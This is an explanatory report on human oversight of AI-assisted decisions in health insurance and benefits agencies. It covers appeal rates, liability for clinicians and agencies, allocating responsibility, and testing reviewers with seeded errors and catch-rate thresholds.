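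### Who appeals, and who wins

Many older Americans get their Medicare cover through private plans called Medicare Advantage plans. The health policy organisation KFF publishes the plans' figures on prior authorisation. These figures include all denials, whether or not AI played a part.

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, or about 470,000. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 380,000.

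The nearest comparison from a benefits system is Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes, which mostly works through private insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large Medicaid insurers denied 14% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 47% of the denials that people appealed. Appeals are rare there too, but insurers don't have to publish how many they receive, so an insurer that reports no reversals may have rejected every appeal or never received one.

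KFF points out that a high success rate for appeals may mean that the first decisions were wrong, or that the requests lacked documents that arrived with the appeals. Either way, patients may have waited for care that the insurer eventually approved.

Insurers would probably have reversed less than 80.7% of the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed, because people with strong cases and helpful doctors are more likely to appeal. But even if only 20% of those denials would have been reversed, that would be about 730,000 requests, nearly twice as many as won on appeal.

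People may not appeal a wrong decision because they are too ill, don't understand the letter, miss the deadline or expect to lose. Most recipients in Robodebt's pilots never made contact. Ji notes that failing to appeal can look like a real choice to an outsider. Appeal rates vary far too much between insurers to be a simple measure of accuracy, from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, which may explain part of the difference. To learn whether unappealed refusals are right, someone has to re-examine a random sample of them.

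### What makes an appeal work

The law in Europe and Britain gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but an agency can technically meet this requirement with a cursory review. Suppose the claimant who can walk to the shop only on good days loses her disability benefit, and a manager confirms the decision after reading the officer's summary and the tool's score. A second person has then approved the decision, but that approval would repeat any mistake in the summary.

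| | Second signature | Working appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The first officer's manager | Someone who had no part in the decision |
| Evidence | The summary and the tool's recommendation | The original documents, any recording, and what the claimant adds |
| Power | Can send the case back | Can replace the decision |
| Timing | Whenever the manager gets to it | A fixed deadline |
| Payment or care | Stops | Continues until the answer |

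The appeal reviewer would hear her say on the recording that she spends two days in bed after a trip to the shop, and could call her to ask how often that happens.

The prospect of independent review may also affect the first stage of an appeal. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid insurers have no such automatic medical review. According to KFF, the US health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic review makes Medicare Advantage plans look harder at their denials. This may help explain why they reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47% for Medicaid insurers. (The 67% covers standard requests at the largest insurers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 80.7% for 2024.) The two programmes differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that automatic review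 caused the difference. Automatic referral also helps people who don't have the energy to appeal twice.

If the agency misses a deadline, the payment should continue or the case should go straight to an independent reviewer. Otherwise the agency loses nothing by delaying.

Continuing payments during appeals is the expensive part, but it costs less than the total paid out because the agency owed some of that money anyway. Suppose 100 people appeal against losing £100 a week, and each appeal takes six weeks. The agency pays out £60,000. If 47 of them win, it already owed £28,200 of that, so the cost is £31,800. Faster appeals would reduce it. Reclaiming the money from everyone who loses would save more but would deter people with good cases from appealing.

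Hospitals and insurers can apply the same rule to treatment that has already begun. Treatment that hasn't started can't be continued, so urgent cases need a faster appeal instead. US rules already set shorter deadlines for first decisions in urgent cases. In 2025, insurers had 72 hours to answer an urgent request and about two weeks to answer a standard one.

### A refusal letter

In an earlier example, an agency refused a man's claim because of one mistyped income figure. Suppose he now applies to renew his housing support and is refused because of the same kind of error, even though the officer looked at his payslip. She could send him this letter.

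> Dear Mr Hall,
>
> I have decided not to renew your housing support, because your income appears to be above the limit.
>
> Our figure for your October income is £2,130. The limit is £1,600. An AI tool copied the figure from your payslip. I checked it and made the decision. I enclose a copy of the payslip, so please tell me if our figure is wrong.
>
> You can call me on the free number above, visit our office or send back the enclosed form. You don't need the internet. A friend or adviser can contact us for you, and we can provide an interpreter or large print. If we have made a mistake, I can correct it myself.
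>
> You can also appeal by 15 January. Tell us if you need longer. An officer who had no part in this decision will read your documents and offer to speak to you. That officer can reverse my decision and will answer within 20 working days.
>
> We will keep paying you until 15 January or, if you appeal, until you have our answer. If you lose, you won't have to repay this money unless you knowingly gave us false information.
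>
> Sana Begum, benefits officer

Mr Hall's payslip shows £1,230, so he can see that someone swapped two digits, and one call is enough to fix it. If the agency had written only that he didn't meet the income criteria, he would have had to guess what was wrong. The agency also has to keep the promises in its letter by giving Ms Begum the time to answer her phone and the authority to correct the decision.

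A health insurer could use the same structure. If it refuses a spinal injection because patients must try physiotherapy first, the letter should state that rule, list the records the reviewing doctor read and say that they included no physiotherapy notes. The patient may know that another clinic has the notes and ask for them. When a missing document caused the refusal, the letter could settle the matter without an appeal.

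## Who answers when an assisted decision goes wrong

One call may be enough to restore Mr Hall's housing support, but people discover some mistakes only when it is too late to undo the harm. Patients, families and courts then want to know who was responsible. Reviewers know this, and it can affect how they use a tool's advice.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), an analysis in *The BMJ*, gives the example of an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. She thinks a lump is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may go through unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, justify skipping a biopsy and reassure the patient. If the lump then turns out to be cancer, treatment starts late and she may be liable for the delay.

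Suppose she disagrees with 100 such flags and is right in 97 cases. If she overrides them all, 97 patients avoid a needless biopsy and 3 get a late diagnosis, and any of those 3 could sue her. If she accepts them all, few of the 97 would sue over a biopsy that looks like sensible caution. Almost all of her legal risk comes from overriding the tool, even though she is nearly always right.

### The moral crumple zone

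Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the person's expense.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but it later emerged that managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

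Safety rules can make it almost inevitable that the human is blamed. An aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. Britain's exemption for ambient scribes has a similar effect because it depends on a clinician's review.

The person nearest to a failure doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could have learned of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and that investigators had spent months on the cause before the public heard about it. An override button can therefore make a reviewer's position worse, because she will look more blameworthy than those technicians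 even if she had 36 seconds per case and no access to the evidence.

Elish chose her cases to explain the idea, so they can't show how often this happens. She also writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and the operators at Three Mile Island did make mistakes.

Many people would still prefer one named professional to be answerable for a decision. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) argues that software has no medical licence or professional duties. Its signatories want every diagnosis and prescription to remain attributable to a licensed clinician who has meaningfully reviewed the patient's circumstances. Without such a person, a patient could be left with a hospital and a software maker that blame each other.

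These two views conflict less than they seem to, because answering for a decision can mean explaining it, facing discipline for it or paying compensation. A clinician who made a decision should always be able to explain it. Discipline is fair only if she had a real chance of getting it right. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions for effective human judgement: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. If an employer denies its reviewers that time, the manager who set the staffing level should answer for the result.

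### Following and rejecting advice in malpractice law

To win a malpractice case in the United States or Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. AI advice matters mostly to breach, where the court asks whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. In the US, a jury usually decides this after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts.

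Because this test favours standard care, legal scholars used to expect it to count against doctors who follow unusual AI advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested that prediction on a representative sample of US adults. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in both countries. The table shows how reasonable participants found the doctor's decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

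| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Following unusual advice did not look worse than rejecting it, contrary to what the scholars had feared. The first and third rows are the most relevant to overrides. In both, the doctor gave the standard dose and the patient was harmed, but in the third the AI had recommended something else. That disagreement lowered the doctor's score by 1.22 points among US adults in 2020 and by 0.42 points in 2023. Among German doctors, the difference was 0.24 points and could easily be due to chance. Americans may have become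 less impressed by AI advice, although the two US surveys also differed slightly in wording and recruitment.

In mock-jury experiments, people judged radiologists more harshly for disagreeing with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality, in one case a brain bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment, with 282 people, that used the same kind of case but varied how often the radiologist had looked at the scan.

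| Experiment | What participants read about the missed brain bleed | Against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| First | No AI was involved | 56% |
| First | The AI missed it too | 50% |
| First | The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often it wrongly clears a scan | About 33% |
| First | The AI found it | Nearly 75% |
| Second | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once, after the flag | Nearly 75% |
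| Second | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after the flag | 53% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. Participants were much more likely to find against the radiologist when the AI had correctly flagged the problem. When the radiologist had read the case both before and after seeing the AI's advice, the share finding against them fell to about what it was without AI, though it was still more than half. Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice may therefore protect reviewers legally, even where it does little for accuracy, but it takes time.

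These experiments can't predict verdicts, because real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice cases settle before trial. Participants also judged only cases in which the patient came to harm, so they would never see the thyroid doctor's 97 correct overrides. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading helps a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too.

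Hospitals can still act on the finding about error rates by recording how often their thyroid tools raise false alarms. A doctor who overruled a flag can then show a court that most flags like it were wrong. Without that record, a jury may assume the tool is almost always right.

### What doctors' organisations propose

The American Medical Association has tried to spread responsibility more widely. Its framework for AI agents, published on 13 October 2026, bases accountability on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, as Kallur summarises it. In the thyroid case, the maker knows most about how the tool fails, the hospital controls who uses it and how much time they have, and the doctor has authority over the patient's care.

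A second AMA document, published later that month, divides liability among doctors, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, notes that the document also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses can require a hospital to cover the vendor's costs if a patient sues, even over a defect the hospital had no means of finding.

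On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates resolved to seek laws that protect doctors from liability when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the doctor when a defective product harms a patient.

The AMA represents doctors, and both proposals would reduce their liability. Protecting overrides would counter the penalty in the mock-jury experiments, but a broad rule could also protect a doctor who dismisses every alert unread. A better rule would protect a doctor who examined the evidence and recorded a reason at the time. Any such rule will need revision as tools improve. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a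 validated tool is so established and accessible that patients can reasonably expect doctors to consider it. After that point, ignoring the tool could itself be careless.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the US bodies that license and discipline doctors. Its 2024 guidance placed responsibility on doctors even when their employer supplies the AI, Law360 reported. In May, FSMB launched a workgroup to write recommendations or model guidelines (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The group is focusing on tools that diagnose or prescribe with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. The 2024 position is hardest to defend for those tools, because a doctor may never have seen the case. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, written after the November elections, describes the draft as still weeks or months away.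 The final recommendations won't be binding, but state boards and legislators could adopt them.

### Shared and enterprise liability

Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to carry legal responsibility for an AI's bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

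Sharing liability requires a way to work out how each party contributed to the harm. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a proposal by Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, to trace the harm through five layers of human choices: the goal the developers set for the system, how they trained it, where and with what safeguards an organisation deployed it, what the user asked of it, and how well anyone monitored it afterwards. If the thyroid tool misses a cancer, for example, the cause might be training data with too few similar patients, or a hospital that ignored earlier complaints.

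This is a sensible way to investigate a failure, but an injured patient shouldn't have to wait for the result to receive money. The patient has no access to the training data or the hospital's complaints file, and each company has a reason to blame a fault in another layer. Enterprise liability avoids this by making the organisation that runs the service pay for harm the service causes, without requiring the patient to identify who was at fault. The hospital chose the tool and set the workload, so it can do the most to prevent a repeat. The main objection is that a small hospital could go bankrupt over a flaw in somebody else's software, so it needs insurance and a right to recover the money from the maker.

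In the EU, patients will also be able to claim compensation directly from the maker. The new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and an injured person has to prove a defect but not negligence. The directive treats companies that embed AI in medical devices as manufacturers, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). It will seldom help people claiming benefits, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a payment that an agency wrongly stopped.

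### Public agencies

Legislation gives a public authority the power to grant or refuse a benefit. The authority can hire a company to run the tool, but it remains responsible for the decision. A claimant who appeals against a Universal Credit decision, for instance, brings the appeal against the department, not the officer or the software supplier. Claimants can't choose another agency, and they have no contract with the supplier to enforce.

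Responsibility can still get lost inside the authority. Suppose a contractor updates a tool, which then starts treating some monthly wages as weekly, so those claimants appear to earn more than four times their real income. The contractor ran every test its contract required, but the policy team that wrote the contract never asked for a test of pay periods. Officers correct the strange figures they notice but have nowhere to report a pattern. Each group has done its job, yet hundreds of people have lost their money. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, calls this the "problem of many hands".

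The British Post Office scandal shows how badly an authority can treat the people nearest to a faulty system. Horizon, the non-AI accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, showed money missing from branch accounts. The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, brought cases against more than 900 of them. The subpostmasters couldn't inspect the system whose figures the prosecutors used against them.

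The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, recommended a permanent public body to run compensation schemes for people wronged by public authorities, and state-funded legal advice for claimants deciding whether to accept a fixed offer. Australia's royal commission on Robodebt focused on prevention. It recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, a clear route to review, and publication of the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

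These are good recommendations, but an auditor may arrive months after a tool goes wrong, so an agency also has to decide in advance who will act on the first day.

### A model allocation

The arrangement below follows the AMA's principle of matching responsibility to control. A deployer could write it into its procedures and its contract with the maker, though it can't override national liability law.

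| Task | Hospital | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Set the tool aside in one case | The treating clinician | The officer deciding the claim |
| Stop the tool for everyone | The senior clinician on duty | The duty manager |
| Allow it to restart | The medical director | The senior official in charge of the benefit |
| Report a suspected fault | Anyone who notices it, the same day | Anyone who notices it, including contractors' staff |
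| Find other people affected | The hospital | The agency |
| Warn other deployers | The maker | The maker |
| Compensate the person harmed | The hospital, which can then claim from the maker | The agency, which can then claim from the contractor or maker |

Stopping the tool should be easier than restarting it. A duty manager who sees ten impossible incomes in a morning shouldn't need the contractor's consent or proof of the cause to stop it. The deployer therefore needs a way to work without the tool for a few days, even if the queue grows. Whoever approves the restart should see evidence that the fault has been fixed, and their budget shouldn't depend on the savings.

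Once an officer reports a fault, such as a wage error, the agency has to search earlier decisions for the same fault and restore payments without waiting for people to appeal. In the EU, deployers of high-risk tools will also have to tell the maker and the authorities about serious incidents. The contract should require the maker to hand over its logs and warn other customers, because another hospital may be using the same faulty version.

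The deployer pays compensation first, so that the injured person has only one organisation to deal with. Many US doctors aren't hospital employees and patients can sue them personally, so their contracts should require the hospital to cover claims that arise from its tools. The deployer should refuse any clause that makes it pay for defects in the maker's product.

The reviewer still has to explain what she did. If the thyroid doctor looked at the scan, wrote down why the lump seemed benign and turned out to be wrong, the hospital should compensate the patient and review the case with the doctor as it would any other missed diagnosis. If she had time to look but signed without opening the scan, she should face discipline. If she had no time, the hospital should investigate whoever set her workload.

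## Testing whether the human role works

Investigating a missed cancer comes too late for that patient, so a hospital or agency has to test its reviewers to find out sooner whether they catch mistakes. Usually it has only a log of who approved each output and perhaps an override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers rejected or changed.

Two officers can have the same override rate in the log even if one corrects far more errors than the other. Suppose each reviews 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong, and overrides 20, a rate of 2%. One officer might correct 18 errors and spoil two good recommendations, while the other corrects one error and spoils 19.

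Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). That figure is ambiguous for the same reason.

Managers can also keep the override rate low. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could officially override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

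### Three entries for each case

A more useful record contains the reviewer's first judgement, the tool's output and the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends also noting the tool's version and, where the output materially affected care, how the clinician interpreted it. The aim is to let someone reconstruct the decision later.

If making a first judgement in every case takes too long, people can do it for a random sample of cases. For AI-drafted notes, *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before they read the draft. A doctor with 20 patients a day would do this about once a day.

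Reviewers may put less effort into a first answer if they know the tool's answer is coming. A hospital can get a more reliable baseline before launch through silent deployment, which means running the tool on current cases without showing staff its output. Hospitals don't always make full use of this method. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 such evaluations, and many more of them reported technical measures of accuracy than checked the output against the patient's actual condition.

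To count right and wrong answers, the deployer also needs to know the correct answer. That answer can come from a later result, such as a biopsy, or from a second decision by someone else. The table shows invented results for 400 benefit claims, each with a yes-or-no answer.

| Officer's first judgement | Tool's output | Final decision | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 308 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 20 |
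| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 14 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

An ordinary log would record only that officers overrode the tool 34 times, or in 8.5% of claims. The full record shows that the tool's advice led officers to correct 30 wrong judgements and to change 12 right ones to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 85% to 89.5%, so the tool helped them.

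Whether the officers helped the tool is less certain. Alone, it was right in 352 claims, or 88%. The officers corrected 20 of its 48 errors and spoiled 14 of its correct answers. That is a net gain of six claims, which could easily be chance. (These counts supply the two reviewer rates in the joint error formula.)

In 32 claims the officer was right at first and the tool was wrong, and in 12 of them she switched to the tool's answer. Reading those 12 files is probably the quickest way to find out what persuades officers to abandon a correct answer.

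"Right" needs a careful definition in medicine. Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that a tool trained to recognise cancer may correctly flag tumours that would never have harmed the patient. A hospital that counted each of those flags as a success could praise doctors for needless operations.

### Comparing override rates

A deployer learns more from override rates by comparing them. Suppose officers override 6% of recommendations in the morning and 2% after four o'clock. If the system assigns cases at random, the drop is probably due to fatigue or the rush to finish, since random assignment rules out a difference in the cases. Without random assignment, the afternoon's cases may be easier.

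Differences between reviewers' override rates need more caution, because some arise by chance. An officer who reviews 500 cases with a true override rate of 3% will usually record between 8 and 22 overrides. In a team of 40 equally careful officers with the same caseload, about two would fall outside that range by chance.

Deployers should also compare how often reviewers correct errors for different groups of patients or claimants, because reviewers don't reliably correct a biased tool. The EDPS describes a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one. They tended to put their employer's interests first. If officers correct wrong refusals less often for claimants who need an interpreter, the overall correction rate won't show it.

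Overrides can also reveal faults in the tool. Dr Luckraj, a former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia, told Pulse+IT that feedback from clinicians' overrides was one of the most valuable safeguards in its AI-supported triage. If twelve officers each write once in a month that the tool read weekly pay as monthly, someone who reads all the override reasons will see a pattern that no single officer would.

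### Deciding a sample again

In blind re-decision, an officer who hasn't seen a claim decides it from the original documents, without seeing the tool's output or the first officer's decision. If the two decisions differ, a senior officer settles the case without knowing which decision was the original.

Careful people also disagree, so two officers should independently re-decide part of the sample. If they differ on 8% of claims, a 10% difference from the original decisions is little cause for alarm. The sample should include any interview recordings, because otherwise both officers may trust the same faulty note.

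The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the tool's confidence is low. It also wants the findings to lead to changes in the tool and in training, because sampling usually finds mistakes only after they have taken effect.

Another weakness of random samples is that they contain few errors when the tool is accurate. If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, a sample of 400 will contain about eight errors, which is far too few to estimate what share of the tool's errors reviewers catch.

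### Seeded errors

Seeded errors solve this problem by placing known mistakes among a reviewer's cases. Airports have a similar system called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. The EDPS recommends this approach both to keep reviewers alert and to measure their performance.

A benefits agency could proceed like this:

1. Collect mistakes the tool has really made, such as misread payslips and quotes cut off halfway. A claimant aged 240 would be too easy to spot.
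2. Build each test case from a closed file, change the identifying details and put the mistake in the tool's output. Prepare other test cases with correct output, to measure how often reviewers reject good advice.
3. Write down what counts as a catch. The reviewer has to correct the planted mistake, since people can edit a draft without noticing what is wrong with it.
4. Give each test case an identity that belongs to nobody, and set the systems for payments, letters and records to reject it. Before the first test, have someone approve a test case and confirm that nothing leaves the system.
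5. Tell staff that there will be test cases and who will see the results, but not when the cases will come. Add a few a week.
6. Show the reviewer the result as soon as she has decided, including any mistake she missed.
7. Count the test cases back out at the end of the day. If three went in and two came out, hold the day's letters and payments until someone finds the third.

A hospital can use the same steps for scans or referrals if it also blocks its prescribing and appointment systems. It should never plant an error in a real patient's record, even briefly, because staff might read the error or another system might copy it before anyone corrects it.

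Hidden tests aren't possible in some kinds of work. A doctor would know that she had never met the patient in an invented consultation note, so the hospital would need an actor or a recorded consultation. In an emergency department, an invented patient in the queue could delay a real one. Simulated shifts are safer there, though staff who know they are in a test will probably check more carefully.

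### From a catch rate to a decision

Suppose the agency seeds 60 errors and its officers catch 42, or 70%. The simplest estimate of the uncertainty is

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 60) = 0.70 ± 0.12

or about 58% to 82%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 80%. Both calculations treat the 60 results as independent. If a few officers handled most of the test cases, the real uncertainty is larger.

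The agency's response should depend on how many mistakes it can accept. If the tool wrongly recommended refusal 400 times a year, and officers caught real errors as often as seeded ones, about 120 wrong refusals would get through, or between 80 and 172 given the interval. To let through no more than 100, officers would need to catch at least 75% of the tool's wrong recommendations.

It should set that minimum before the test, so that the results can't influence the choice. A simple rule is to continue if the whole interval is above the minimum, stop if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise redesign the review and test again.

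| Minimum catch rate | Where the interval of 57% to 80% lies | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Above the minimum | Continue |
| 75% | On both sides of it | Redesign and retest |
| 85% | Below the minimum | Stop |

The kinds of error officers missed can show what to redesign. If they caught 26 of 30 wrong figures but only 16 of 30 omissions, the screen should probably show the original passage next to the summary. More reminders about payslips would not help. Until the retest, a second officer could check every refusal.

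The retest has to be larger than the agency might expect. If officers catch 51 of 60 errors, or 85%, the bottom of the interval is 74%, just short of the minimum. If they catch 102 of 120, which is the same rate, the bottom rises to 78% and the agency can continue. The agency should also check how officers handled the test cases with correct output, because they can raise their catch rate by rejecting almost everything.

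Stopping means no longer relying on the tool for that step. The agency could go back to deciding claims without a recommendation and still use the tool to find documents. Removing the officers because they failed the test would leave claimants with the tool's errors and no check on them.

A deployer needs stopping rules besides the catch rate. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes a staged rollout, with a decision at each stage to expand, revise or stop. Expansion requires evidence of safety, benefit and fit with the workflow, and the kind of evidence is specified beforehand. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* suggests triggers such as important missed cases, unacceptable differences between patient groups, and predicted risks that no longer match patient outcomes. Each trigger needs a numerical threshold and a named person who must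 act on it, or staff will argue about what "unacceptable" means while the tool stays in use.

### What only the organisation can see

Even a reviewer who catches most seeded errors may not notice that the tool is getting worse. In the heart-sound trial, few participants mentioned without being asked that their tool had become less reliable, although by the end it was wrong every time.

A tool can get worse without anyone changing it, which engineers call drift. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists causes such as new kinds of patients, different equipment and changes in how staff code diagnoses. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that the decline may affect only one hospital, one generation of devices or one group of patients.

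For example, if a tool's error rate rises from 3% to 9% for the 1,000 claimants who need an interpreter and stays at 3% for the other 9,000, the overall rate rises only to 3.6%. A manager could easily dismiss that as noise. An officer who sees two such claimants a week would be even less likely to notice the increase.

Software updates are easier to prepare for, provided the supplier announces them. The hospital should keep its own record of the version in use and be able to return to the previous one. Before staff use a new version, the hospital can run it on a fixed set of old cases with known answers. It should then repeat the seeded-error test with errors typical of the new version, because reviewers have learned to look for the old version's errors.

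*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight of AI into three layers. People in the real-time layer check individual outputs, those in the systemic layer look for patterns across many cases, and those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. In the paper's example of an AI tool that scores recorded job interviews, a hiring manager might notice that one applicant's recording is poor. It takes a technician with the combined data to see that scores are too low for people whose first language isn't English. A compliance officer then judges whether that is discrimination.

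All three must tell each other what they find. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their planning template for this example, they noticed that two officially appointed overseers could each leave the job to the other.

They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is the right goal, but serious harm is often rare and may come to light years later, so deployers also need earlier measures. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for people to reduce harm. The first is taking over when the tool fails, which deployers can test by rehearsing a breakdown. The second is detecting the tool's mistakes, which they can test by seeding errors. The third is doing better together with the tool than either would alone, and testing that requires a comparison like the one for the 400 claims.

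The EDPS recommends regular external audits that cover how much reviewers rely on the tool, when they see its output, whether the screen and the available time let them step in, and whether the organisation welcomes disagreement. It also calls for standard measures of how well oversight works. Neither document sets a pass mark, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that the legal requirements are hard to turn into tests. Until regulators do this, deployers will have to set and defend their own minimums.

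### How rarely anyone checks

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that none of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil doesn't name the review behind this count, and hospitals may do some monitoring that studies leave out, so the count doesn't justify the article's claim that oversight "vanishes" at launch.

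A small British study points in the same direction, though. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments in the NHS and found that monitoring plans and stopping rules were among the less complete items when the tools went live or pilots began. Two deployments is a very small sample, and nobody checked whether different assessors would have given the same scores.

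Hospitals can't assume that somebody else has done the testing. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence on every AI device US regulators had cleared up to December 2025 and found only three that researchers had evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Hospitals that want to monitor AI themselves also have little research to guide them. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, describe the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse and varied.

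Public services have a similar gap. The VioGén audit found that officers agreed with the tool's score 95% of the time, but that rate can't show whether they would notice a dangerously low score. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' fairness analyses examined which claimants its tool referred for checks, not whether caseworkers spot a bad referral. Researchers could study how Allegheny County's hotline workers handled wrong scores only because the software malfunctioned. A planned test would have produced similar evidence without exposing families to the fault.

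### Cost, surveillance and gaming

These tests take less time than the review they check. Sixty seeded cases at 4 minutes each take 4 hours, and re-deciding 200 claims from scratch at 12 minutes each takes 40 hours. Together, that is about a fifth of one day's reviewing for the agency with 34 reviewers working 6 hours a day. Preparing the cases, blocking the payment system and settling disagreements will take more time, but an agency with 34 reviewers can spare enough staff time to find out whether they make a difference.

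A clinic with two doctors might need years to collect 60 results. Small clinics could share a bank of test cases and pool their results, as long as they use the same tool in much the same way.

Staff have good reason to worry about surveillance. Records of which pages an officer opened, how long she took and which errors she missed could easily be used to score her, much as Cigna scored its doctors. The EDPS notes that reviewers can exercise real authority only if they don't fear consequences for overriding the tool. An officer who expects punishment for a missed error may start to override anything doubtful, which would harm claimants in another way.

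The numbers are also too small to rank people fairly. If six officers share the 60 seeded errors, each gets ten. If an officer catches seven, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40% to 89%, so she could be one of the best in the office or one of the worst. Managers should normally see only the team's results, and individual results should go only to the officer and her trainer. Staff representatives should agree to these rules before the first test. The rules should make an exception for anyone who repeatedly signs files without opening them, because claimants need protection from that, even if the exception makes the system less popular with staff.

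Staff are likely to game any measure that managers reward. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output, and a target for overrides would be no better. Officers who had to override 5% of recommendations could meet the target by changing trivial details. They might also learn to recognise test cases by an odd reference number, or warn each other about them. Managers who want a good result can choose test errors that are easy to spot.

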